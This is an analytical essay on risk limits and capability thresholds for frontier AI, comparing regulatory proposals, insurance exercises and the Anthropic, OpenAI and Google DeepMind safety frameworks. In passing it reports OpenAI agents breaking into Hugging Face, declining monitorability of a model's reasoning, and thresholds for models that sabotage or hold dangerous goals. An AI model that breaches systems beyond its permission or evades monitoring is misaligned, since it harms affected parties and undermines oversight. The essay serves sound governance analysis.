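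Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and many have settled on 1 in a million for one person's yearly risk of death. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British commission accepts a yearly probability of 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss office accepts 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator that wanted to copy a number would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

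Maritime regulators used a more systematic method. They worked out how much benefit justifies one death from data on aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefit by company revenue. Applied to AI, this method would not count a scientific discovery that earned the developer nothing. Koessler and colleagues still think that cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because AI may offer benefits that no other industry can match.

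### Why the number would inform decisions but not determine them

A numerical limit on risk lets a regulator compare different dangers in the same unit, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one risk while ignoring a larger one. If the regulator sets the limit in advance, the company can't estimate its risk first and then decide that this amount is acceptable. The company is also free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

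Critics object that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless uses, and that its maker can neither foresee all the consequences nor answer for them. Koessler and colleagues accept the point but note that tort and criminal law face the same problem and handle it by limiting which consequences a person is responsible for. They think a risk limit makes most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm and involve no downstream developer whom a court could hold accountable. Another objection is that choosing a level forces people to put a value on human lives and on future generations. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

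They treat unreliable estimates as the most serious objection. They point out that there are few past incidents to draw on, and that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers.

Their solution is to use the risk limit mainly to set capability thresholds. An analyst would work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level would become the threshold that the company checks for in its routine tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge rules rather than individual plants.

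The company could also compare its risk estimate with the limit directly. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests or tell its board or the regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. But the proposal lets a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This seems too generous, because the company has an interest in avoiding a stricter threshold and also gets to judge whether the evidence for one is good enough.

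### Paired indicators of danger and safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more binding limit. A developer would commit to a risk tolerance and have to suspend development if its safeguards couldn't keep risk below it.

The tolerance would ideally be a probability multiplied by a severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance could instead be the probability of a described event, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then divide the tolerance among the capabilities it wants to build. A company that wants a model that is better at programming might allocate a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks and leave less for everything else.

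Next, the developer breaks each path to harm into steps and asks experts to quantify them. The experts might say which hacking tasks a model would need to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then form a benchmark whose scores indicate real-world risk, which ordinary benchmark scores usually don't.

The developer can now write a rule with two measurements in it. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through the model's capabilities, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the danger reaches one level, the safeguards must reach another. In the example that Campos and colleagues give, which they call fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires "cyber security level 3". The purpose is to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in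 economic damage below 1%. (Their wording is damages "below" $500 million, presumably a slip for "above".)

Any two of the risk tolerance, the danger level and the safeguard level determine the third. In practice, few good safeguards exist against the worst risks, so capability is the main thing developers can adjust.

Control indicators can cover protection against theft of the model, or the number of conversations each month in which users bypass its restrictions. For very capable models, the framework also requires positive evidence that the model won't cause harm. When the framework appeared in early 2025, nobody could provide such evidence with high confidence.

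The developer keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release, using tests designed to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Outsiders check the methods and run their own tests.

Campos and colleagues concede that linking a test score to an amount of real-world risk remains challenging, so an actual rule containing terms such as "60%" and "level 3" could look much more precise than the evidence behind it. An explicit risk tolerance would at least show outsiders what the developer is aiming for. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graders scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because its framework referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

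### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 200 criminal groups a year try to shut down a hospital network. Without a certain AI model, 1% of them succeed. With it, 3% do. Each success causes $50 million in damage. The model's marginal risk is then:

200 × (0.03 − 0.01) × $50 million = $200 million a year.

The law, also invented, allows a model to add at most $1 billion in expected damage a year. The model passes because it adds $200 million, a fifth of the limit. The table shows how the expected damage changes if one input at a time is ten times higher or lower.

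| Input changed | New value | Added damage per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $200 million | Pass |
| Groups per year | 2,000 | $2 billion | Fail |
| Groups per year | 20 | $20 million | Pass |
| Success rate without the model | 10% | Below zero | Pass |
| Success rate without the model | 0.1% | $290 million | Pass |
| Success rate with the model | 30% | $2.9 billion | Fail |
| Success rate with the model | 0.3% | Below zero | Pass |
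| Damage per success | $500 million | $2 billion | Fail |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $20 million | Pass |

A tenfold increase in the number of groups, in their success rate with the model or in the damage per attack would change the result from a pass to a fail. The success rate without the model matters less. It was already small, so lowering it tenfold hardly changes the result. Raising it tenfold makes the result negative, which would mean that the model protects hospitals. That could be true if the model helps defenders more than attackers, but a regulator should first check whether the two success rates come from comparable studies.

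An analyst would normally be unsure of several inputs at once. Suppose she is 90% confident that the number of groups, the added success rate and the damage per success each lie within a factor of ten of her estimate. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way on a logarithmic scale, her 90% range for the added damage runs from about $4 million to $11 billion a year. The median is still $200 million, with about a one in four chance that the true figure exceeds the limit. But the average is nearly $4 billion, because a few very bad possibilities raise it sharply. The model therefore meets the limit if the law applies it to the median, but not if the law uses the average.

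Recent risk models handle this sort of uncertainty with Bayesian networks, which link the factors in a scenario and record how the probability of each depends on the others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from attacks without AI, then uses human experts and language models to estimate how each factor would change given an AI model's scores on Cybench and another hacking benchmark. Sampling the network many times produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure. The analysis also separates how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty, which shows which factor to study next. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, and argues that thresholds should be quantitative despite the uncertainty so that people can tell when they are getting close to one.

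### Margins of safety

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), written for a cybersecurity center at the University of California, Berkeley, describes two ways to test whether the help a model gives attackers is below a threshold. A developer can check whether the average estimate falls below it, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval does. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends a larger study before anyone draws a conclusion.

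The hypothetical hospital model would fail badly if judged by the upper end of its range, $11 billion. To pass with the same uncertainty, its central estimate would have to fall below about $19 million, roughly a tenth of its current value. The developer could pass by adding safeguards to lower the estimate or by taking better measurements to narrow the range. An upper-end test therefore gives developers a reason to learn more about their models, which partly answers the complaint that the estimates are too poor to use. The drawback is that a harmless model may be delayed while researchers collect the data.

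The Berkeley group also wants a margin for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Because the developer can't recall such a model, the threshold might be halfway to the ability of a human expert. The group says some thresholds should be set as if there were no safeguards, since attackers can get round virtually all of them. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

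It also warns against using existing models as the only baseline for marginal risk. If a rule allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, risk can grow to 2.6 times its original level after ten releases without any company breaking the rule.

The recommended thresholds contain few numbers, however. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model exceeds the limit if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as technical manuals. When the group illustrates a numerical version, it uses the placeholders x%, y% and z%. Part of the reason is that the group's subject is broad and includes discrimination, inequality and unwelcome changes in a society's values. Raman and colleagues fear that relying only on probabilities would focus attention on the dangers for which meaningful probabilities exist.

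They also hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, whereas Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets a limit should always take benefits into account. The two positions are closer than they sound, since regulators in other industries often refuse to consider benefits once a risk exceeds the limit, even though benefits influenced where they set it. The positions conflict over a model that might cure many diseases but might also help someone start an epidemic. If benefits can affect the limit, whoever sets it can raise it for a sufficiently promising model.

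### Limits for extinction

Proposals for AI treaties often aim to prevent disasters that could kill everyone. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compare the thresholds in these proposals and find that most are amounts of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) rather than maximum probabilities of disaster. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10<sup>25</sup>, which is 10,000 times higher. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Another proposal relies on the terms "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk.

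Inspectors can verify computing power fairly easily, but a government cannot tell from limits on computing power how much risk of extinction it is accepting. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so the proposals provide for regular revisions of the limits.

Existing rules for other industries give very different answers when applied to human extinction. They were not designed for that, so the comparison is only an illustration. One common rule limits an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. If everyone would die in the same event, each person's risk equals the probability of the event, so the rule would allow a 1 in a million chance of extinction per year, or about 1 in 10,000 per century.

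Koessler and colleagues cite Dutch nuclear guidance as an example of aversion to large accidents. The guidance divides the permitted probability of an accident by 100 for every tenfold rise in deaths. It allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. For 8 billion deaths, the formula gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 64 billion trillion. No analyst could show that a model meets such a limit, so in practice it would ban any model for which someone could describe a credible route to extinction. Even a limit of 1 in a million would be extremely hard to show compliance with, for an event that has never happened.

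### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Insurers have some experience of estimating losses from unprecedented events. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue that the US government should use that experience for AI, as it already does for terrorism.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a program that shares the losses from extreme terrorism between insurers and the government. Since 2016 the Treasury has run an annual "data call". Its insurance office writes a detailed scenario, and insurers estimate what the event would cost and how much they and the government would each pay. A third party collects the answers and passes them on in anonymous, aggregated form. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond.

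In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplied the coordinates of the crash, the types of buildings affected and assumptions about how quickly the cloud service would recover. In an earlier exercise, an attack on nuclear plants with a large radioactive release produced losses of more than $240 billion.

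An AI version would replace the terrorists with, say, a model that brings down a payment system. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the theoretical reason for such exercises: analysts tend to infer future risks only from past experience, and they can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't thought of. War games already produce AI scenarios, but they rarely end with an estimate of the total loss. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

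The exercise would improve estimates of an attack's severity but not its likelihood, because insurers start from a scenario in which the attack has already happened. In the hospital example, they could replace the guess of $50 million per successful attack with a much better figure, but the regulator would still have to find out how many groups attack and how often the model helps them succeed. The figures would also be of limited use for harms that no insurance policy covers.

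Carpenter and colleagues expect the objection that AI disasters, unlike a plane crash in Virginia, could be global and could trigger one another. They reply that insurers already assess many of the kinds of loss that would result, such as those from a cyberattack, for other reasons. They add that terrorism looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 but now has a thriving insurance market. That comparison somewhat overstates what private insurers take on, since the government pays most terrorism losses above a certain level. But the data call doesn't depend on the comparison, because an insurer can estimate a loss without offering to cover it.

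Many insurers are reluctant to offer AI cover. According to EconoFact, they lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses, and OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock-market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build a market for AI insurance.

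### The incentive to report a low number

A developer has an incentive to underestimate its model's risk because a low estimate lets it release the model, whereas an insurer that underestimates a risk it covers loses money. The method also gives developers wide latitude to choose assumptions that lower the estimate. In the hospital example, a developer whose honest estimate was $2 billion could get below the limit by assuming a third as many criminal groups.

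Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators check the estimates or make their own. Companies might also have to use outside assessors and give each only one step to estimate. For a biological attack, one assessor might consider how a model helps attackers acquire the organism, and another how it helps them release it. An assessor who sees a single step will find it hard to aim for a particular total. But the estimates are multiplied together, so if five assessors each lower theirs by a fifth, the combined estimate falls by about two-thirds. Separate assessors therefore help only if they don't share an interest in a low result.

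Another remedy is to make developers pay for mistakes. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, funded by the frontier companies, that would enforce standards and have companies review one another's incidents. Because each company would share the cost of a rival's accident, it would have a reason to question whether the rival is too optimistic about risk. This incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because companies can't lose more than they own.

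### Who may choose the number

Nearly everyone in this debate wants public authorities to take a leading role in choosing the limit. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the companies. Campos and colleagues want regulators to choose through a democratic process. Until regulators do so, they propose that each developer consult the public, state its own risk tolerance and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Raman and colleagues add that countries differ in how much harm they can withstand, since infrastructure damage that a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic in a poorer one. This complicates the choice for any single government, because developers offer the same models worldwide.

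*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found broad support among experts for sharing the decision on where to set thresholds. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part in the autumn of 2024. Most of the invitations went to an OECD network of policy experts, and the rest to other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43), mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

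Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They also wanted a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), with different limits for different harms (1.22). Support for numerical thresholds was weaker (0.62), and about a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed. As sources for a risk limit, expert opinion, other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, while the risks people accept in everyday life scored almost zero.

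Survey participants' average response was 0.00 on whether a company should be barred from releasing a model that exceeds a risk limit. But they agreed that such a model needs closer scrutiny before release (1.49), which is roughly the role Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had proposed for risk limits a few months earlier. This overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Schuett also led the survey, and the questionnaire drew on the earlier paper and had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea.

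Participants were lukewarm about the paper's main recommendation, that risk limits should help to set capability thresholds (0.56). Those from outside the private sector tended to agree (0.70) with a related statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk limits, while those in the private sector were neutral on average (−0.08).

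## Company safety frameworks and their capability thresholds

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. They also promised to set thresholds at which such risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", to explain how they chose the thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. California now requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's Code of Practice also relies on them.

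Most companies chose capability thresholds, so their frameworks describe what a dangerous model could do but seldom specify how much risk is too much. A capability threshold can control a release only if a test can show whether a model has reached it, the result triggers a safeguard, and someone decides whether the safeguard is good enough.

### Anthropic and automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organizations relying on them. The fourth concerns automated research and development. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, the other dangers could arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

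Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the company's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace has doubled when one year brings an 81-fold gain.

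Testing for this is difficult. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's own report of that name, models now score too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the results to show much. The company therefore has to rely heavily on estimates of how fast AI is improving.

In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. If the usual gain is ninefold in a year, a factor of 1.97 makes it 76-fold and a factor of two makes it 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated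 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this conclusion on its general pace of progress and the models it expects to build, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

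Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time faster progress shows up in finished models, the research behind them is already over. But Zinner points out that outsiders cannot assess the forecast, since Anthropic has withheld some of the evidence as commercially sensitive. There is also some doubt about which duties now apply. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the threshold, but it has said that its newest model is not above it.

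Anthropic does not have to stop when the threshold is met. It plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and an internal team that finds more ways around the company's safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined.

Anthropic recommends considerably more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this threshold should make "a strong argument" that not even a powerful state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. Anthropic says it aims to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", but it doesn't give a probability for "low" or a test for "strong". It also writes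 that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. They must explain whether the model's benefits justify its risks, but there is no stated level of risk at which they must refuse to release it.

Companies can hold back models even when their safety frameworks don't require it. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Meeting the research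 threshold did not by itself require a pause on releases. The company's leaders made that decision, and presumably they can reverse it.

### OpenAI and hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, hacking and AI self-improvement, and describes a High and a Critical level for each. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition gives the severity needed for a risk threshold but not the probability.

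In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this as the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). These tests match the wording of OpenAI's threshold much better than Anthropic's growth estimates match the wording of its own. An expert can check whether an attack works, although someone still has to judge how many systems count as "many".

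A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI then released Astra with what it called stronger safeguards.

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents as a stronger requirement than before. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. The system card that reported Astra's hacking ability also reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor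 the model's written reasoning. No one can tell from the phrase "sufficiently minimize" how large a decline would be too large.

Under an earlier rule that sounded stricter, OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). That rule applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so OpenAI could in principle have released a very capable model by rating its safeguards highly. The present framework rates capability separately, which makes it harder for a company to obscure a dangerous ability with a low overall risk score. However, it no longer has a named limit on the risk remaining after safeguards. Safety experts were divided over the change in 2025, and some praised the clearer categories.

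By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. Astra was approaching the Critical level, and OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

### Google DeepMind and weapons

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if the help it gives to attackers with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording is closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but it has no figure for probability or severity.

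The company's tests have an alert threshold that a model should reach before the critical level. In August 2025, under an earlier wording, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for this danger. It added safeguards as a precaution and released the model. If a model reaches the critical level, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before general release. An early alert gives the company time to act before it is certain of the danger, but the company also sets the standard for the safety case.

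### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" that grew stricter as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy did not quantify "acceptable", but the commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

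In October 2024 Anthropic loosened some details of its safety framework. It stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six and dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. Its reasons were that the most accurate tests kept changing, that testing so often left too little time to test well, and that nobody could yet predict what buffer was needed.

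These reasons came partly from experience. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from other rounds, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that the policy needed more flexibility. A critic could agree about tracking compliance but object that a company's failure to follow a rule does not justify loosening it.

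In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third level of security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users accessing an unguarded one.

The largest change came in February 2026, when a new version of Anthropic's framework replaced the general promise to pause with separate lists of what the company planned to do and what the whole industry ought to do. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

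Anthropic explained this as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches their overall standard. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other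 cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

In exchange, the public gets more information. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, against which it grades itself. It has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, TheZvi welcomed the August 2026 report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. He also noted that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, and said he would want one next time.

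In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. This criticism is narrower than a claim that the risk was high, but it matters a great deal because the company's policy relies on strong arguments instead of fixed limits.

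Anthropic revised the research threshold again on July 8, 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. The company clarified that AI does not cross the threshold by doubling the pace of progress if progress overall is no faster than before, because the threshold was intended for the start of runaway self-improvement. For example, if AI capabilities have always grown ninefold a year but would now grow only threefold without AI's help, then AI has doubled the pace, from tripling once a year to tripling twice. But it might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

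That is a reasonable definition of runaway self-improvement, but a less suitable measure of how much the company depends on AI for its research. That dependence may also be dangerous. Anthropic decided how to define the danger while it was assessing how close it had come. The timing is not evidence of bad faith, since Anthropic published the change with its reasons and declared the revised threshold met four months later.

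### Marginal risk and its baselines

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need to recruit. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests imagining that the team would otherwise have only the best AI models of 2023, which adds older models as a second baseline. Because the year is fixed, a new model can't appear harmless just because the previous one was nearly as capable.

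OpenAI's framework allows the company to "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

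A hypothetical example illustrates the problem with using rivals as the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is 100 in a million before any AI model appears. Two companies take turns releasing models, and each new model adds 20 in a million to the existing risk. Both companies follow a rule that limits marginal risk to 25 in a million.

| Release | Company | Yearly risk after release, per million | Added since the rival's last model | Added since the world without AI |
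|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | B | 140 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | A | 160 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | B | 180 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | A | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| 6 | B | 220 | 20 | 120 |

Every release passes if the companies use the rival's latest model as the baseline, even though the risk has doubled by the fifth. If they used the world without AI as the baseline, the same rule would block the second release. A regulator might set a higher limit with the fixed baseline, but that limit would at least apply to the total increase in risk.

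The problem can also arise when neither company releases first. If both release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other one. Each model then has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two together cause the entire increase in risk.

Developers still have good reason to consider marginal risk. When a dangerous capability is already freely available, blocking one more product that has it may deprive users of the product's benefits without protecting anybody. A fixed baseline can also penalize a later developer for risks an earlier one created. The French railway principle GAMAB avoids some of these difficulties because it starts from a system whose safety people already accept, but nobody has shown that the public accepts the risk from rival AI models.

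Anthropic tries to limit the abuse of such comparisons. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the oversight trust must also approve the report. These rules are a useful check on careless arguments, but they would not prevent any of the six releases in the table if the board and trust agreed.

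### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in December 2025. Its researchers scored each framework on every criterion, giving their reasons and ways to improve. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

No company scored 25% or more on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already identified. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing, which makes it hard to tell later whether they have broken a promise.

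The researchers calculated that a company combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices reached 75% and the median company 20%. Many of these improvements would require no scientific advance. For example, seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who are common in other industries. For analysing and evaluating risk, even the combined best practices reached only 39%.

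Low scores do not prove that the companies behave recklessly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines written commitments, which may be weaker or stronger than actual practice, and checks whether a commitment exists more than whether it is good. A company could earn marks for stating a clear risk tolerance that most people would find far too high. The criteria come largely from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the assessment, so companies that reject that approach will score badly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since rewritten.

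The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes a broader scorecard, the AI Safety Index. Its July 2025 edition had 33 indicators in six domains and covered safety practices outside the frameworks. Anthropic again came first, with a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

The two assessments agree on which company leads and that its rivals are weak, but their grades are not directly comparable. SaferAI measures frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, while the institute also gives credit for other things companies do. The institute's index might be more useful to someone choosing a safer supplier, but a regulator wondering whether a framework could serve as a legal standard would learn more from SaferAI's assessment.

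### The case for company thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has described "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". Nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves before anyone had seen a meltdown, but an AI developer may not know what its next model will be able to do, let alone how criminals would use it. Once the model exists, however, the developer can test it for particular abilities without first estimating how often attacks will happen.

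Companies also want to be able to correct their mistakes quickly. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company concluded that this level did not justify the stronger safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. If a legislature had written the original threshold into law, developers might have spent years guarding against a lesser danger while neglecting a more serious one.

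This argument is strongest for abilities that experts can test directly, such as breaking into a browser. It is weaker for automated research, where the tests have saturated and the company has to compare actual progress with an estimate of progress without AI. Capability thresholds also work poorly when the weak point is the safeguard. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen conversations for chemical and biological dangers. According to the blog commentary on its report, Anthropic retrospectively raised its rating of that risk, but not above "low". Without a number for "low", outsiders cannot tell how large a gap would have required Anthropic to withdraw a model.

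The more basic objection is that the company sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the safeguard and can revise all three. Even honest engineers may prefer whichever defensible reading of the evidence lets their work continue, and competition and investors add to the pressure. Participants in the OECD survey firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone. The people most exposed to a catastrophe have no vote in any of the three companies.

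Outside review helps with part of this. METR obtained confidential data, publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and showed that a reported acceleration of "less than a factor of 2" was very nearly two. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected its findings. This is much better than relying on the company's word. But such a reviewer can only comment, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on release.

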